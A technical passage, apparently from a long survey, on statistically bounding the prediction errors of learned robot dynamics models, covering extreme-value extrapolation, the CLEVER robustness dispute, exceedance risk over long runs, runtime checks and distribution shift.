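| Arm, obstacles | 1,696 | 0.37 | 0.156 | 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

The quadrotor completed 500 plans among obstacles and the arm completed 20, all without a collision. A planner that used the same kind of model but ignored the error bound and the limits of the data had an average tracking error of 10.6 on the quadrotor, compared with 0.003 for the planner that accounted for both.

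Under the feedback law, each tracking error is the model's error at one step, so the last column tests the bound directly. The bound held in every reported run, by a wide margin for the quadrotor and by about 4% for the arm among obstacles. This is better evidence for the bound than an absence of collisions. It is weaker evidence for the 93% figure, because the 500 quadrotor plans all relied on one set of estimated constants. If those constants are right, every run should succeed, so the 500 plans count as only one trial of that figure.

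The arm data may also fail to meet the method's requirement of independent samples, because the transitions came from recorded expert movements and random perturbations around them. The 275 transitions form only 137 pairs with no shared transitions. Reusing transitions allows up to 37,675 pairs, but these are not independent, and a standard error that treats them as independent can be too small.

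Slopes are also harder to extrapolate than residuals. A pair of points has a slope close to L only if the points lie near the steepest place, are close together, and are aligned with the steepest direction. If the steepness has a smooth peak inside the region, a slope within s of L requires the pair to meet each of these conditions to within about √s. The position contributes a factor of s^(d/2) to the probability, the separation another s^(d/2), and the direction s^((d−1)/2). Adding the exponents gives β = (3d − 1)/2 for slopes, nearly three times the value for residuals.

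With the quadrotor's twelve state and input variables, β would be 17.5. If the power law held over the whole range, the largest of a million slopes would typically fall 44% short of L. The shape ξ would be only −0.057, and the estimate of L would depend heavily on the extrapolation.

### A comparison with the largest training error

Most robots have fewer inputs than states, so they cannot cancel an error in one step. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) uses a controller that shrinks the distance to the planned path at a known rate. The error bound also varies from point to point. At each point, it is the smallest value, over all training points, of the training error plus L times the distance to that training point. The same estimator supplies L and the constants that describe the controller.

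Two of the paper's comparison methods use a single maximum error everywhere, much like the recipe, but they take it from training data rather than held-out data. Each entry below is the number of simulated tasks in which the robot left its computed tube.

| Error bound and planning region | Car, 50 tasks | Quadrotor, 65 tasks | Rope, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local bound, near the data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
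| Largest training error, near the data | 0, but no plan in 19 | no plan in any | 6 |
| Largest training error, anywhere | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Local bound, anywhere | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The single maximum error was too large to plan with on the quadrotor, and on the rope, a simulated system with 22 states, it was too small to be safe. In the last row, the estimate of L that worked near the data failed in nearly every task once the planner could go elsewhere, because the slopes there were steeper than any in the sample.

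These results are strong evidence for using a local error bound and staying near the data, but they do not show how much the extrapolation contributed. None of the four comparisons that Chou and colleagues ran replaces the fitted endpoint with the largest observed slope, and the planner might have done just as well with that slope.

The slope method remains in use. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) assumes a known Lipschitz constant for the dynamics and suggests estimating it from an existing data set. It uses a procedure from a 1996 paper by Wood and Zhang, which fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the maximum slope from each batch and takes the distribution's endpoint as the estimate. The 2026 paper's description includes no goodness-of-fit test and adds no margin. Without a margin, the estimate will be too low about half the time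 even if all the assumptions hold.

### Noisy robots

The slope method fails when the data are noisy, because noise can make the slope between two nearby transitions very large. In d dimensions, the chance that two random points lie within a distance h of each other is proportional to h^d. The chance that a noisy slope exceeds s therefore falls only as 1/s^d. This is a Fréchet tail with ξ = 1/d, so the slopes have no finite upper endpoint, however small the noise.

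*Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this on three systems. Fits to the slopes gave shape parameters of 0.62 for a simulated ten-state quadrotor, 0.33 for the Crazyflie, a small real quadrotor, and 0.16 for the Jackal, a real wheeled robot. All three are positive, so the older method gave no finite bound for planning.

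They therefore returned to the residuals and trained a second network, q(x, u), to predict the largest error in each state variable at each state and input. For every validation transition, they subtracted q from the size of the actual error and kept the largest difference across the state variables. They then fitted the generalised extreme-value distribution to block maxima of these differences. If the fitted shape parameter is negative, the distribution has a finite upper endpoint, and the new error bound is q(x, u) + φ, where φ is the upper confidence limit on that endpoint. The method assumes that the noise is bounded. It needs five estimated constants, each with 99% confidence, so the overall confidence is 0.99^5, or about 95%.

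φ was 0.0075 for the simulated quadrotor, from 100,000 validation transitions, and 0.0178 for the Crazyflie, from 10,800 transitions that were thinned out to make them closer to independent. The simulated quadrotor flew 20 plans five times each, the Crazyflie flew 20 plans three times each, and the Jackal drove 8 plans three times each. Every run stayed within its computed tube. The planner never routed the Jackal across a patch of artificial rough terrain on the floor, where q was large. When the planner checked only the planned path for collisions, and not the tube around it, 40% of the Jackal's runs hit a barrel.

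These are some of the best hardware results for any method of bounding model error. They are partly due to q, which describes most of the variation in the error and leaves only a small difference to extrapolate. An engineer could use the same idea with a simple maximum, by taking the largest held-out value of that difference instead of the fitted endpoint.

### A good fit with the wrong endpoint

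Knuth and colleagues point out that their probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The maxima of finite batches can closely follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite endpoint, even if the errors have no upper limit. For example, the maxima of Gaussian errors in batches of 100 closely resemble a reverse Weibull distribution with ξ ≈ −0.13 and an endpoint 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. With batches of 1,000, the apparent endpoint rises to 6.7 standard deviations, and it keeps rising as the batches grow. Repeating the fit with larger batches therefore helps check whether the endpoint is stable, but 1,000 transitions make only ten batches of 100, which is too few to fit three parameters well.

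The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a weak check on the choice of distribution here. A reverse Weibull distribution with β = 6 differs from a Gumbel distribution by at most 0.04 in cumulative probability when both have the same location and scale, and by less after refitting. With 500 block maxima, the test rejects a fit at the 5% level only if the empirical and fitted distributions differ by more than about 0.06. It will therefore usually accept either family, even though only the reverse Weibull has an upper endpoint. The standard test also assumes that the parameters were fixed beforehand. Fitting them to the same maxima brings the curve closer to the data and makes the test even less likely to reject a fit.

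Fitting only the reverse Weibull family, as in the 2021 work, makes this worse, because that family always gives a finite maximum. The generalised distribution used in 2022 at least allows a positive shape, which means no finite maximum. Batch maxima can converge to the Gumbel family even when the true maximum is finite, as they do for the tail 1 − F(r) = exp(−r/(1 − r)), which ends at r = 1. So the limit need not be the reverse Weibull, as Chou and colleagues reason it must be when the true maximum is finite and the batch maxima converge.

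The margin added to the endpoint requires β > 2, which is the same as ξ above −0.5. *Indirect Statistical Inference with Guaranteed Necessity and Sufficiency* (2025) summarises the underlying result, which comes from a 1985 paper by Smith. When β > 2, maximum likelihood has its usual properties, including approximately normal errors. For β between 1 and 2, an estimate generally exists, but its errors do not follow the usual theory. For β below 1, there is usually no estimate, because the likelihood grows without limit as the candidate endpoint approaches the largest observation, and a solver may return w. Bücher and Segers (2016), in *On the maximum likelihood estimator for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution*, found a gap in Smith's proof and gave a complete proof for β > 2.

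For a smooth peak, β = d/2, so β is at most 2 in a system with four variables or fewer, and the usual standard errors for a fit to the residuals are unjustified. This matters less in practice because, with so few variables, the sample maximum is already close to the endpoint, provided the data cover the region.

That proviso is the most serious limitation. Extrapolating from the largest residuals assumes that larger errors follow the same pattern, but the error at the damaged joint in the cart's track does not. If no transition starts on the joint and the other residuals are uniform up to 0.05 m, the estimated endpoint will be very close to 0.05 m, with a narrow confidence interval, even though the true worst case is 0.7 m.

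### The dispute over CLEVER

Researchers working on image classifiers had already argued about this problem in 2018. A small change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) estimates how large the change must be. If the network's top-scoring class leads another by a margin m, and L is the Lipschitz constant of that margin near the image, no change smaller than m/L can reverse their order. The paper estimates L by sampling the steepness of the margin at random nearby images, in 500 batches of 1,024, and fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima. The estimate of m/L is called the CLEVER score.

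Weng and colleagues' own results show that a good fit does not guarantee an accurate estimate of L. For the classifier Inception-v3, the fit passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for every image, but for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, the score was larger than the size of a change that an existing attack had used to fool the network. In each of these cases, the estimate of L must have been too low. Weng and colleagues note that the scores were too high by a fairly small amount, and for two other large classifiers the proportion was at most 4%.

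They also tried Wood and Zhang's slopes between pairs of points, the approach Knuth and colleagues later used for dynamics, but it did much worse. On one small classifier with 3,072 input values, the average score was about 2.5, while the attack succeeded with an average change of only 0.37. This fits the calculation of β for slopes, because in thousands of dimensions the line between two random points almost never runs in the steepest direction.

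The theorem does not apply to some networks. Weng and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, is made of linear pieces, so its steepness takes only finitely many values. In large enough batches, nearly all the maxima equal the highest value instead of following one of the three families. The estimate is then right exactly when the sample includes a point from the steepest piece.

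Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a classifier, rounding each input to the nearest of many levels. The combined function is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled slope is zero and the classifier looks perfectly robust, although it is as easy to fool as before. A true staircase has no Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaced its jumps with steep ramps. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling one as small as desired. He added that the user gets no warning when the samples miss the ramps.

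Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is for designers who can see inside the network. Such a designer knows about the staircase and can compute the slopes as if it were absent. Weng and colleagues did this for a 121-layer classifier whose inputs had been rounded to fewer colour levels. For randomly chosen target classes, the average score was 0.26, compared with 0.36 without the rounding, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust. They considered Goodfellow's concerns resolved.

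The reply is reasonable for a network whose code is available, but not for a physical robot, because an engineer who does not know about a steep region in the true dynamics cannot remove it from the calculation. Goodfellow's objection is therefore stronger for learned dynamics models than for the classifiers he had in mind.

### The case for extrapolating anyway

An engineer who uses w as a worst-case bound is in effect using it to estimate the endpoint, but w is never above the endpoint and almost always below it. Extrapolation corrects this bias by an amount that depends on the data, unlike a fixed safety factor. In the example tail with 1,000 residuals, the median maximum must be multiplied by 1.0007 for β = 1, 1.03 for β = 2 and 1.42 for β = 6 to reach the endpoint. A fixed factor of 1.5 is much larger than needed in the first two cases and only just enough in the third. It is too small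 for β = 8, which corresponds to sixteen variables and requires a factor of 1.67.

The method's assumptions are also explicit. The samples must be independent and cover the region, and the tail must be close enough to its limiting shape. A reviewer can question each assumption separately, and larger blocks or new data can reveal some violations. The earlier proof that no finite upper limit is valid for every distribution still applies, so a stated confidence of 97.5% is valid only if these assumptions hold.

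The fitted endpoint is therefore more useful for showing that a bound may be too small than for proving that it is large enough. Suppose the cart's held-out maximum w is 0.05 m, but a fit to the residuals gives an endpoint of 0.08 m with an upper confidence limit of 0.12 m. The stronger controller passes on the 1 m track only for bounds below 0.1 m, so it passes at the fitted endpoint but fails at the upper limit. This gives the engineer a reason to collect more data before trusting the pass, which w alone would not have given. A fitted endpoint of 0.051 m would be less informative, because a track with a damaged joint could produce the same fit.

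## From one prediction step to a long run

The statistical guarantee covers one new transition, but the containment proof needs the residual at every transition in a run to be at most w. If w is below the worst-case residual, a long enough run will almost certainly include a residual above w. Engineers who still trust the reachable set argue that one such residual rarely takes a system out of it. Both claims are easy to test on the cart.

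### The chance of at least one exceedance

Suppose that the N held-out residuals and the next m residuals are exchangeable and have no ties. Put all N + m of them in one list. The largest is equally likely to be in any position, and m of the positions belong to the run. The run contains an exceedance exactly when the largest value in the list is one of its own, so

**P(at least one exceedance in m steps) = m/(N + m).**

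With N = 1,000, the chance of at least one exceedance is 2% over 20 steps, 50% over 1,000 and 90% over 9,000. At ten steps a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. Akella and colleagues derived the bound for their wheeled robot from 600 observations, so a 200-step test has a 25% chance of at least one exceedance.

Wilks, in *Recurrence of Extreme Observations*, derived the same formula in 1958 by asking how long one has to wait for a new value above the old maximum. The chance of an exceedance stays at or below 5% only if the run has at most N/19 steps, which is 52 for the cart. A 95% chance of seeing one takes 19N steps, or 19,000. The average wait is infinite, because a few held-out sets contain a value so extreme that almost nothing exceeds it. A 1,000-step run needs 19,000 held-out transitions to keep the chance of an exceedance to 5%, and 99,000 to keep it to 1%.

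These probabilities are averages over held-out sets. If a particular w has exceedance rate ε, the chance of at least one exceedance in m steps is at most mε by the union bound, which holds even if the steps are dependent. If the steps are independent, the chance of no exceedances in m steps is (1 − ε)^m. The table uses ε = 0.3%, the 95% confidence upper bound on the exceedance rate from 1,000 held-out transitions.

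| Steps m | Average chance, m/(N + m) | Chance at ε = 0.3%, 1 − (1 − ε)^m | Union bound, mε | Expected exceedances, m/(N + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 5.8% | 6% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 9% | 26% | 30% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 95% | over 100% | 1 |
| 9,000 | 90% | almost 100% | over 100% | 9 |

The union bound is only slightly loose for short runs but is useless after about 330 steps. The product is not much better by then, so the weakness comes mainly from the one-step guarantee rather than the method of combining steps.

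The last column follows because each new residual exceeds w with probability 1/(N + 1), and expected values add even when events are dependent. Exceedances are dependent because every residual is compared with the same w. Marques (2023) works out the exact consequences in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. After j steps without an exceedance, the chance that the next residual exceeds w falls to 1/(N + j + 1). If the first step is an exceedance, the chance of another at the second step is 2/(N + 2), about double the original chance. A 9,000-step run has nine exceedances on average, but because of this dependence it has a 10% chance of none and a 12% chance of twenty or more.

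The results above are distribution-free. If an engineer assumes a tail shape for the errors, a modest increase in the bound can cover a much longer run. For Gaussian errors, keeping the chance of any exceedance during the run to 1% requires a bound of 3.5 standard deviations for 20 steps and 5.0 for 20,000.

Another way to avoid adding up steps is to hold out whole runs and score each by its largest error. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference* (Hashemi, Qin and colleagues, 2023) used a separate guarantee for every state variable at every time step. A quadcopter with 12 variables and 100 steps needs 1,200 guarantees, and by the paper's formula, 99.99% confidence in all of them requires 24 million calibration runs (half that would satisfy the condition behind the formula). *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical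 Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) used the largest weighted error of each run instead, which requires about 10,000 runs. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) uses the same kind of score, as do Ma, Kantaros and colleagues in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), who call the union bound overly conservative. If the recipe's 1,000 held-out transitions form 50 runs of 20 steps, w is unchanged, and the probability that the next 20-step run contains an error above w is 1/51, still about 2%. The only change is in the assumptions, because now only the runs have to be exchangeable, and the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way.

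### How much error the computed set can absorb

An exceedance breaks the proof, but the cart may still be inside the computed set. Let H(k) be the half-width of the error interval after k steps, so that H(k+1) = aH(k) + w, and let e(k) be the cart's distance from the predicted path, as before. The slack s(k) = H(k) − |e(k)| is the distance from the cart to the nearer edge of the interval. Since e(k+1) = ae(k) + r(k),

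s(k+1) ≥ a·s(k) + w − |r(k)|.

A residual smaller than w adds to the slack, and an exceedance uses some of it up. The cart leaves the interval only if a residual is larger than w + a·s(k). Suppose the cart is exactly on its predicted path after 20 steps with the stronger controller (a = 0.9), when H is 0.44 m. The next residual would have to be larger than 0.445 m, almost nine times w, for the cart to leave the interval.

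At the start of a run, however, if the cart's position is known exactly, s(0) is zero, so any exceedance at the first step puts the cart outside the interval. This is harmless here because the track ends at 1 m, and a cart that has left an interval of 0.05 m may be only 0.06 m from the middle.

Random errors rarely push the cart outside the computed interval, even when some of them exceed w. Suppose the residuals are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding w. Over 1,000 steps with a = 0.9, the chance of at least one exceedance is 63%, but the chance that the cart is ever outside the interval is about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the first step. Even if the chance of a large residual falls only as 1/size², the chance of leaving the interval is about 1%. The engineers are therefore right about errors like these, and counting exceedances greatly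 overstates the risk that the cart leaves the interval.

Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, built a verification method on this observation. They compare two bounds on how far a random system strays from its noise-free path. The worst-case bound takes a level b that the noise probably never exceeds during the run and adds it up at every step, as the recipe does with w. Their own bound applies to zero-mean noise with light tails, which includes any zero-mean noise with a hard limit. It replaces the geometric sum by the square root of a sum of squares:

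b·√(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2k−2)).

For a = 1, this is the difference between k and √k. If the cart's residuals have mean zero and never exceed 0.05 m, the recipe's half-width after 1,000 steps is 50 m. Their formula gives 7.8 m, which holds for the whole run with 99% probability. A companion paper, *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024), proves that the underlying single-time bound cannot be improved without further assumptions.

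### Errors that keep their sign

The square-root growth depends on errors cancelling. A constant bias of 0.01 m per step, one-fifth of w, moves the same cart 10 m in 1,000 steps, which is beyond 7.8 m but within the recipe's 50 m.

A learned model is likely to have such biases. Without noise, the same state and input always give the same error, so if the controller holds the cart near one position, the error there repeats at every step. If that error is +0.05 m, any increase takes the cart outside the reachable set. A steady error of 0.06 m, as in the earlier example, leaves it 0.09 m outside after 20 steps with a = 0.9.

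With a = 1.1, the same residual puts the cart 0.57 m outside. The extra 0.01 m from the first step alone has grown to 0.06 m by then, whereas with a = 0.9 it has shrunk to about a millimetre. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), gains above 1 are the norm in chaotic systems and in manipulation with a lot of contact. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026), training a cart-pole model to predict several steps ahead did not by itself stop its error from growing steadily over long closed-loop predictions. The error stayed bounded once the training also regularised the model's internal representation.

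Slack remains under mild instability because the computed interval grows along with the accumulated error. With a = 1.1, independent residuals spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05 m typically add up to 0.42 m after 20 steps, while the interval's half-width is 2.86 m. Strong instability leaves less slack relative to the interval's width. With a = 2, the first residual accounts for half of the worst-case total, so later residuals are unlikely to cancel it.

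### When an exceedance leads to untested states

The slack argument relies on residuals being no larger after an exceedance than before it. They could be larger, because the exceedance may move the system to states where nobody tested the model.

Similarly, when a model predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes the next input, so accumulated error shifts the states at which the model is evaluated, as *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on quadrotor control, explains. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that this matters most once the predicted path leaves the training data. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound with the same geometric sum as the cart's, but the proof requires the one-step bound to hold at every state and action the rollouts visit.

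For the physical cart, suppose the held-out runs never went further than 0.35 m from the middle. Beyond that, the track slopes, and every residual is 0.12 m outwards. Late in a run with the stronger controller, when the interval is close to its full half-width of 0.5 m, the cart is at 0.20 m. A single residual of 0.18 m then takes it to 0.36 m, which is well inside the computed set but on the slope. The next two steps take it to 0.44 m and then to 0.52 m, which is outside the set. Twelve steps later it runs off the end of the track.

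Only one residual in this run was unusual for where it occurred. The formula m/(N + m) gives the chance of that first exceedance but does not apply to later steps, because residuals on the slope are not exchangeable with the held-out ones.

### Checking the bound during the run

A controller can compute each residual as soon as the sensors report the next state, and compare it with w. Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, built such a check for a quadrotor that was learning to control its height. The model's acceleration error was unknown but assumed to be bounded. For a symmetric bound of ±b, the check computes a reliability margin of 1 − |r|/b, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 at the bound and negative beyond it. Akametalu writes that "all theoretical safety guarantees are lost" when the margin is negative.

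The check is therefore meant to trigger earlier, for example when the margin falls to 0.1, which for the cart corresponds to a residual of 0.045 m. The share of held-out residuals above this level roughly indicates how often the check will trigger.

The method computes a safety value V in advance for every state. V is the smallest distance to the floor or ceiling that the quadrotor will have from then on under the safest control and the worst-case disturbance. At first, the learning controller may act freely wherever V is above a threshold of zero. After an alarm, the method raises the threshold to the current V and applies the safest control whenever V is at or below it, so the quadrotor should not enter any state less safe than its present one.

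The guarantee then requires much less of the bound than the containment proof does. The alarm has to come before an actual exceedance, and for some level between zero and the current value of V, the bound has to hold along the boundary of the region where V exceeds that level. The bound can be wrong everywhere else because the quadrotor moves continuously and has to cross that boundary to leave the region. The cart in the running example moves in discrete steps, so it could jump over the boundary.

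Akametalu tested the check with a bound one-tenth the size of the one in an earlier experiment. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground twice in about a minute. With it, the quadrotor detected the mismatch immediately, retreated to the region with the highest safety value, and avoided the ground. But it could hardly do its task, because the model was wrong everywhere and the allowed region kept shrinking. The retreat can therefore help even without the guarantee, which did not cover this test because the residuals were above the bound from the beginning.

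Other checks switch to a separate fallback controller. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) monitors errors in the estimated state instead of the model's residuals. At every step, its controller plans both a normal course and a fallback that leads to a safe recovery set. Both plans begin with the same input, so the fallback is still available if an alarm comes one step later. The guarantee holds only if the monitor misses no fault before the alarm. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves a theorem about safety after a detected violation, assuming that the fallback recovers an acceptable state and that the system follows its model from there.

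Once the sensors have measured the cart's position, the accumulated error no longer matters, and the engineer can start a new reachability computation from that position. With the stronger controller, a cart anywhere on the track stays on it as long as every later residual is at most 0.1 m, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. The stronger controller is therefore a useful fallback for the weaker one.

But the residual is available only after the step is over, so if the damaged joint throws the cart off the track, the alarm comes too late. The new computation also needs a disturbance bound, and w has just proved too small. A long run without an alarm also proves little about rare faults. By Marques's formula, 9,000 steps without an alarm reduce the chance that the next residual exceeds w from one in 1,001 to one in 10,001, provided that conditions stay the same.

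### Counting exceedances and set exits together

Most experiments count either the disturbances that exceed the bound or the runs that leave the tube, but not both. Shi and Jones checked whether their box had contained every disturbance, while Knuth and colleagues checked whether each run had stayed in its tube. Neither check shows how often a disturbance that exceeds the bound causes a run to leave the tube.

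Hashemi and colleagues (2024) count both, but for the largest weighted error over a whole run rather than for one-step residuals. They calibrated the error bound on simulated runs, then tested it on the simulator with stronger noise. The figures below are for the bound without any adjustment for the stronger noise.

| System | Runs with all errors within the bound | Runs entirely inside the computed set |
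|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, 12 variables, 100 steps | 49.64% | 100% |
| Time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator (unstable), 50 steps | 55.73% | 56.52% |

Half of the quadcopter runs broke the bound but none left the set, whereas nearly every oscillator run that broke the bound also left the set. Instability could explain this difference, but so could the amount of room each set had to spare. The quadcopter's starting region was 0.4 wide in each of six variables, and an approximate method enlarged its set. The oscillator started in a square 0.005 wide, and an exact method computed its set. Both computations added the error bound once for each time point, so, unlike in the recipe, the spare room did not come from repeated worst-case errors.

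A direct test of the recipe would use long closed-loop runs and record, for each run, the number of residuals above w, whether the state left the computed set, and whether it reached an unsafe state. Each run should have about as many steps as there are held-out transitions, so that residuals above w are common. The engineer should also repeat the test with w recomputed from new held-out data, because w depends on which transitions happened to be held out, and this affects every run that uses it. The systems should include an unstable loop and a loop whose controller holds the state still, where errors are most likely to repeat.

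If 299 independent runs contain an exceedance and none of them leaves the set, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of such runs leave it. That would justify trusting the set for that system well beyond N/19 steps. If exits follow exceedances as closely as they did for the oscillator, m/(N + m) is a fair estimate of the chance that a run leaves the set.

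## When deployment differs from the held-out data

The formula m/(N + m), like the coverage formula before it, assumes that residuals during deployment come from the same source as the held-out ones. This assumption can fail because a new controller takes the system to new states, transitions from one run resemble each other, the engineer has already used the held-out data to choose the model, or the system has changed since the data were recorded.

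### A new controller visits new states

Engineers often record their data before they have designed the controller they want to verify. Suppose every recorded run of the cart used the stronger controller, u = −0.3x. The input is then always the same multiple of the position, so their effects cannot be separated using these data. The model g(x, u) = 0.9x, which ignores the input, fits these runs as well as 1.2x + u and has the same maximum held-out error, 0.05 m. If the engineer uses g to verify the weaker controller, u = −0.1x, the recipe certifies runs of any length because the predicted gain is 0.9, but the true gain is 1.1. At 0.5 m from the middle, g is wrong by 0.1 m even without noise, and the cart keeps drifting outwards.

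More held-out data from the same controller would not reveal the mistake. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) uses the term "identifiability trap" for a similar problem, in which a controller holds a system so close to equilibrium that it moves too little for a network to learn its dynamics.

Even with the same controller, the reachable set contains states that no recorded run visited. If the cart's residuals are independent and spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05 m, the cart rarely goes more than 0.2 m from the middle under the stronger controller, but the computed interval extends to 0.5 m. The certificate also covers the rare runs that reach 0.45 m, where the data contain no measurements of the model's error. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026) similarly argues that a learned controller's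 small error on the samples does not guarantee stability, because stability depends on the error over every state the closed loop can visit.

*From Forecasting to Feedback* (2026) compares learned models of tokamaks, which confine hot plasma with magnetic fields. The models were trained under four sets of conditions, and each was tested on data from all four. In each test condition, the model trained under that condition had the lowest error.

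### How far coverage can fall

Let P be the distribution of held-out transitions and Q the distribution in deployment. Their total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single event. Once w is fixed, "the residual is at most w" is one such event, so

**coverage under Q ≥ coverage under P − TV(P, Q).**

The cart's track slopes beyond 0.35 m, and every residual on the slope is 0.12 m. The held-out runs never reached the slope. In deployment, 5% of steps start on it and the other 95% are like the held-out ones, so the total variation distance is 5%. If w covered 99.9% of residuals before, it now covers 0.95 × 99.9% = 94.9%. Coverage has dropped by almost the full 5 percentage points that the total variation bound allows, and residuals now exceed w in about one step in 20, up from one in 1,000.

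The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If the residuals on the slope were only 0.02 m, the distance between the transitions would still be 5%, but coverage would not fall at all. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that comparing the distributions of the residuals is enough, and these can be much closer together than the distributions of the full transitions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of residual size, is smaller still. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) has an example in which the total variation bound on the coverage loss exceeds 100%, and so gives no guarantee, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version still gives an interval with 90% coverage in large samples.

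The experiments in which Hashemi and colleagues made a simulator noisier after calibration come close to the worst case.

| System | Intended coverage | Estimated total variation distance | Coverage without correction | Coverage with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, noise × 1.8 | 80% | 14% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadcopter, noise × 2.2 | 70% | 24% | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Unstable oscillator | 77% | 21% | 55.7% | 95.9% |

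(The noise multipliers apply to the noise covariance.) The oscillator lost 21 percentage points, about as many as the distance allows.

### When the bound changes the controller

The bound can also fail when the controller itself uses it, for example to decide how far to stay from an obstacle. Changing the bound then changes where the system goes, which changes the model's prediction errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this circular dependence invalidates the bound.

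In one example, the state x has to stay above zero. The model is dx/dt = u, but the true dynamics are dx/dt = −(1 + x)u. The data-collecting controller applies u = −0.3 for two seconds from random starts between 0 and 1. This makes x rise, so every recorded run is safe, and in 90% of runs the model error never exceeds 1.34. The new controller takes 1.34 as its bound and applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x, which according to the model pushes x up hard enough to overcome any error within that bound. In reality it pushes x down. The model error starts at 2.5 or more in every run, so the bound never holds, and x always ends up below zero. The example shows that good coverage on recorded data gives no protection by itself, although an engineer would probably have noticed that this model predicts motion in the wrong direction.

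A less contrived test used a simulated robot crossing a maze of 17 round obstacles, with a coverage target of 90%. Calibrating the bound once, under the initial controller, gave 66.8% coverage. Recalibrating it after every change of controller gave 87.2%, still below the target because each new bound changed the controller again. No run hit an obstacle with either method, so here too the errors that exceeded the bound did no harm. Calibrating once worked well on an inverted pendulum.

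Their remedy is to recalibrate and add an allowance for the next change. If r is the current bound and q the threshold calibrated under the current controller, the next bound r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ limits how much the largest error on a run can change per unit change in the bound. With κ = 0.3, coverage in the maze rose to 99.8%, and the bound settled within about two rounds. The weak point is κ, which they derive from Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and from a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. They suggest that the engineer may estimate this factor from data, which brings back the difficulty of estimating any worst-case slope from a sample.

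The same circularity occurs when other agents react to the controller. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) handles it with a similar allowance.

### Prediction errors compared with states

Some quantities are much less sensitive to the controller than others. In their paper on conformalized reachability, Huang and colleagues showed this on a simulated linear system with five state variables and Gaussian noise. They fitted a linear model to 100 runs of five steps and calibrated on another 100. For each calibration run, they predicted all five steps from the initial state and the recorded inputs, scaled the errors by their typical size at each step, and used the largest scaled error as the run's score. The second-largest of the 100 scores set the size of the error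 box, which they added to the set of all predictions. This guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of new runs from the same source stay inside the enlarged set.

They compared this with two methods that calibrate on the states themselves. One measures how far each run's states lie outside the set of model predictions. The other uses no model and scales a box around the average training state at each step. In all the data, starting states were drawn at random from a box and inputs at random from an interval. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 test runs that stayed inside the computed sets, averaged over 20 repeats of the calibration.

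| Test runs | Calibrated on prediction errors | Calibrated on states, with model | Calibrated on states, no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the data | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Starts at the corners of the box | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| Inputs from a feedback controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner starts, constant extreme input | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

For the last row, Huang and colleagues chose the start and input that take the system furthest from its central path. Such runs stay near the edges of the prediction set, where the calibration runs seldom went, so a threshold based on the states is too small for them. The more reliable sets have about six times the volume at the final step.

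The prediction set allows for every starting state and input, and this slack accounts for part of the coverage in the first column. The share of runs whose error score stayed below the threshold is a stricter test, and it also varied little, from 97.7% to 98.1% across the four conditions.

The reason is simple for a linear system. The one-step residual is

r(t) = noise(t) + ΔM·(x(t), u(t)),

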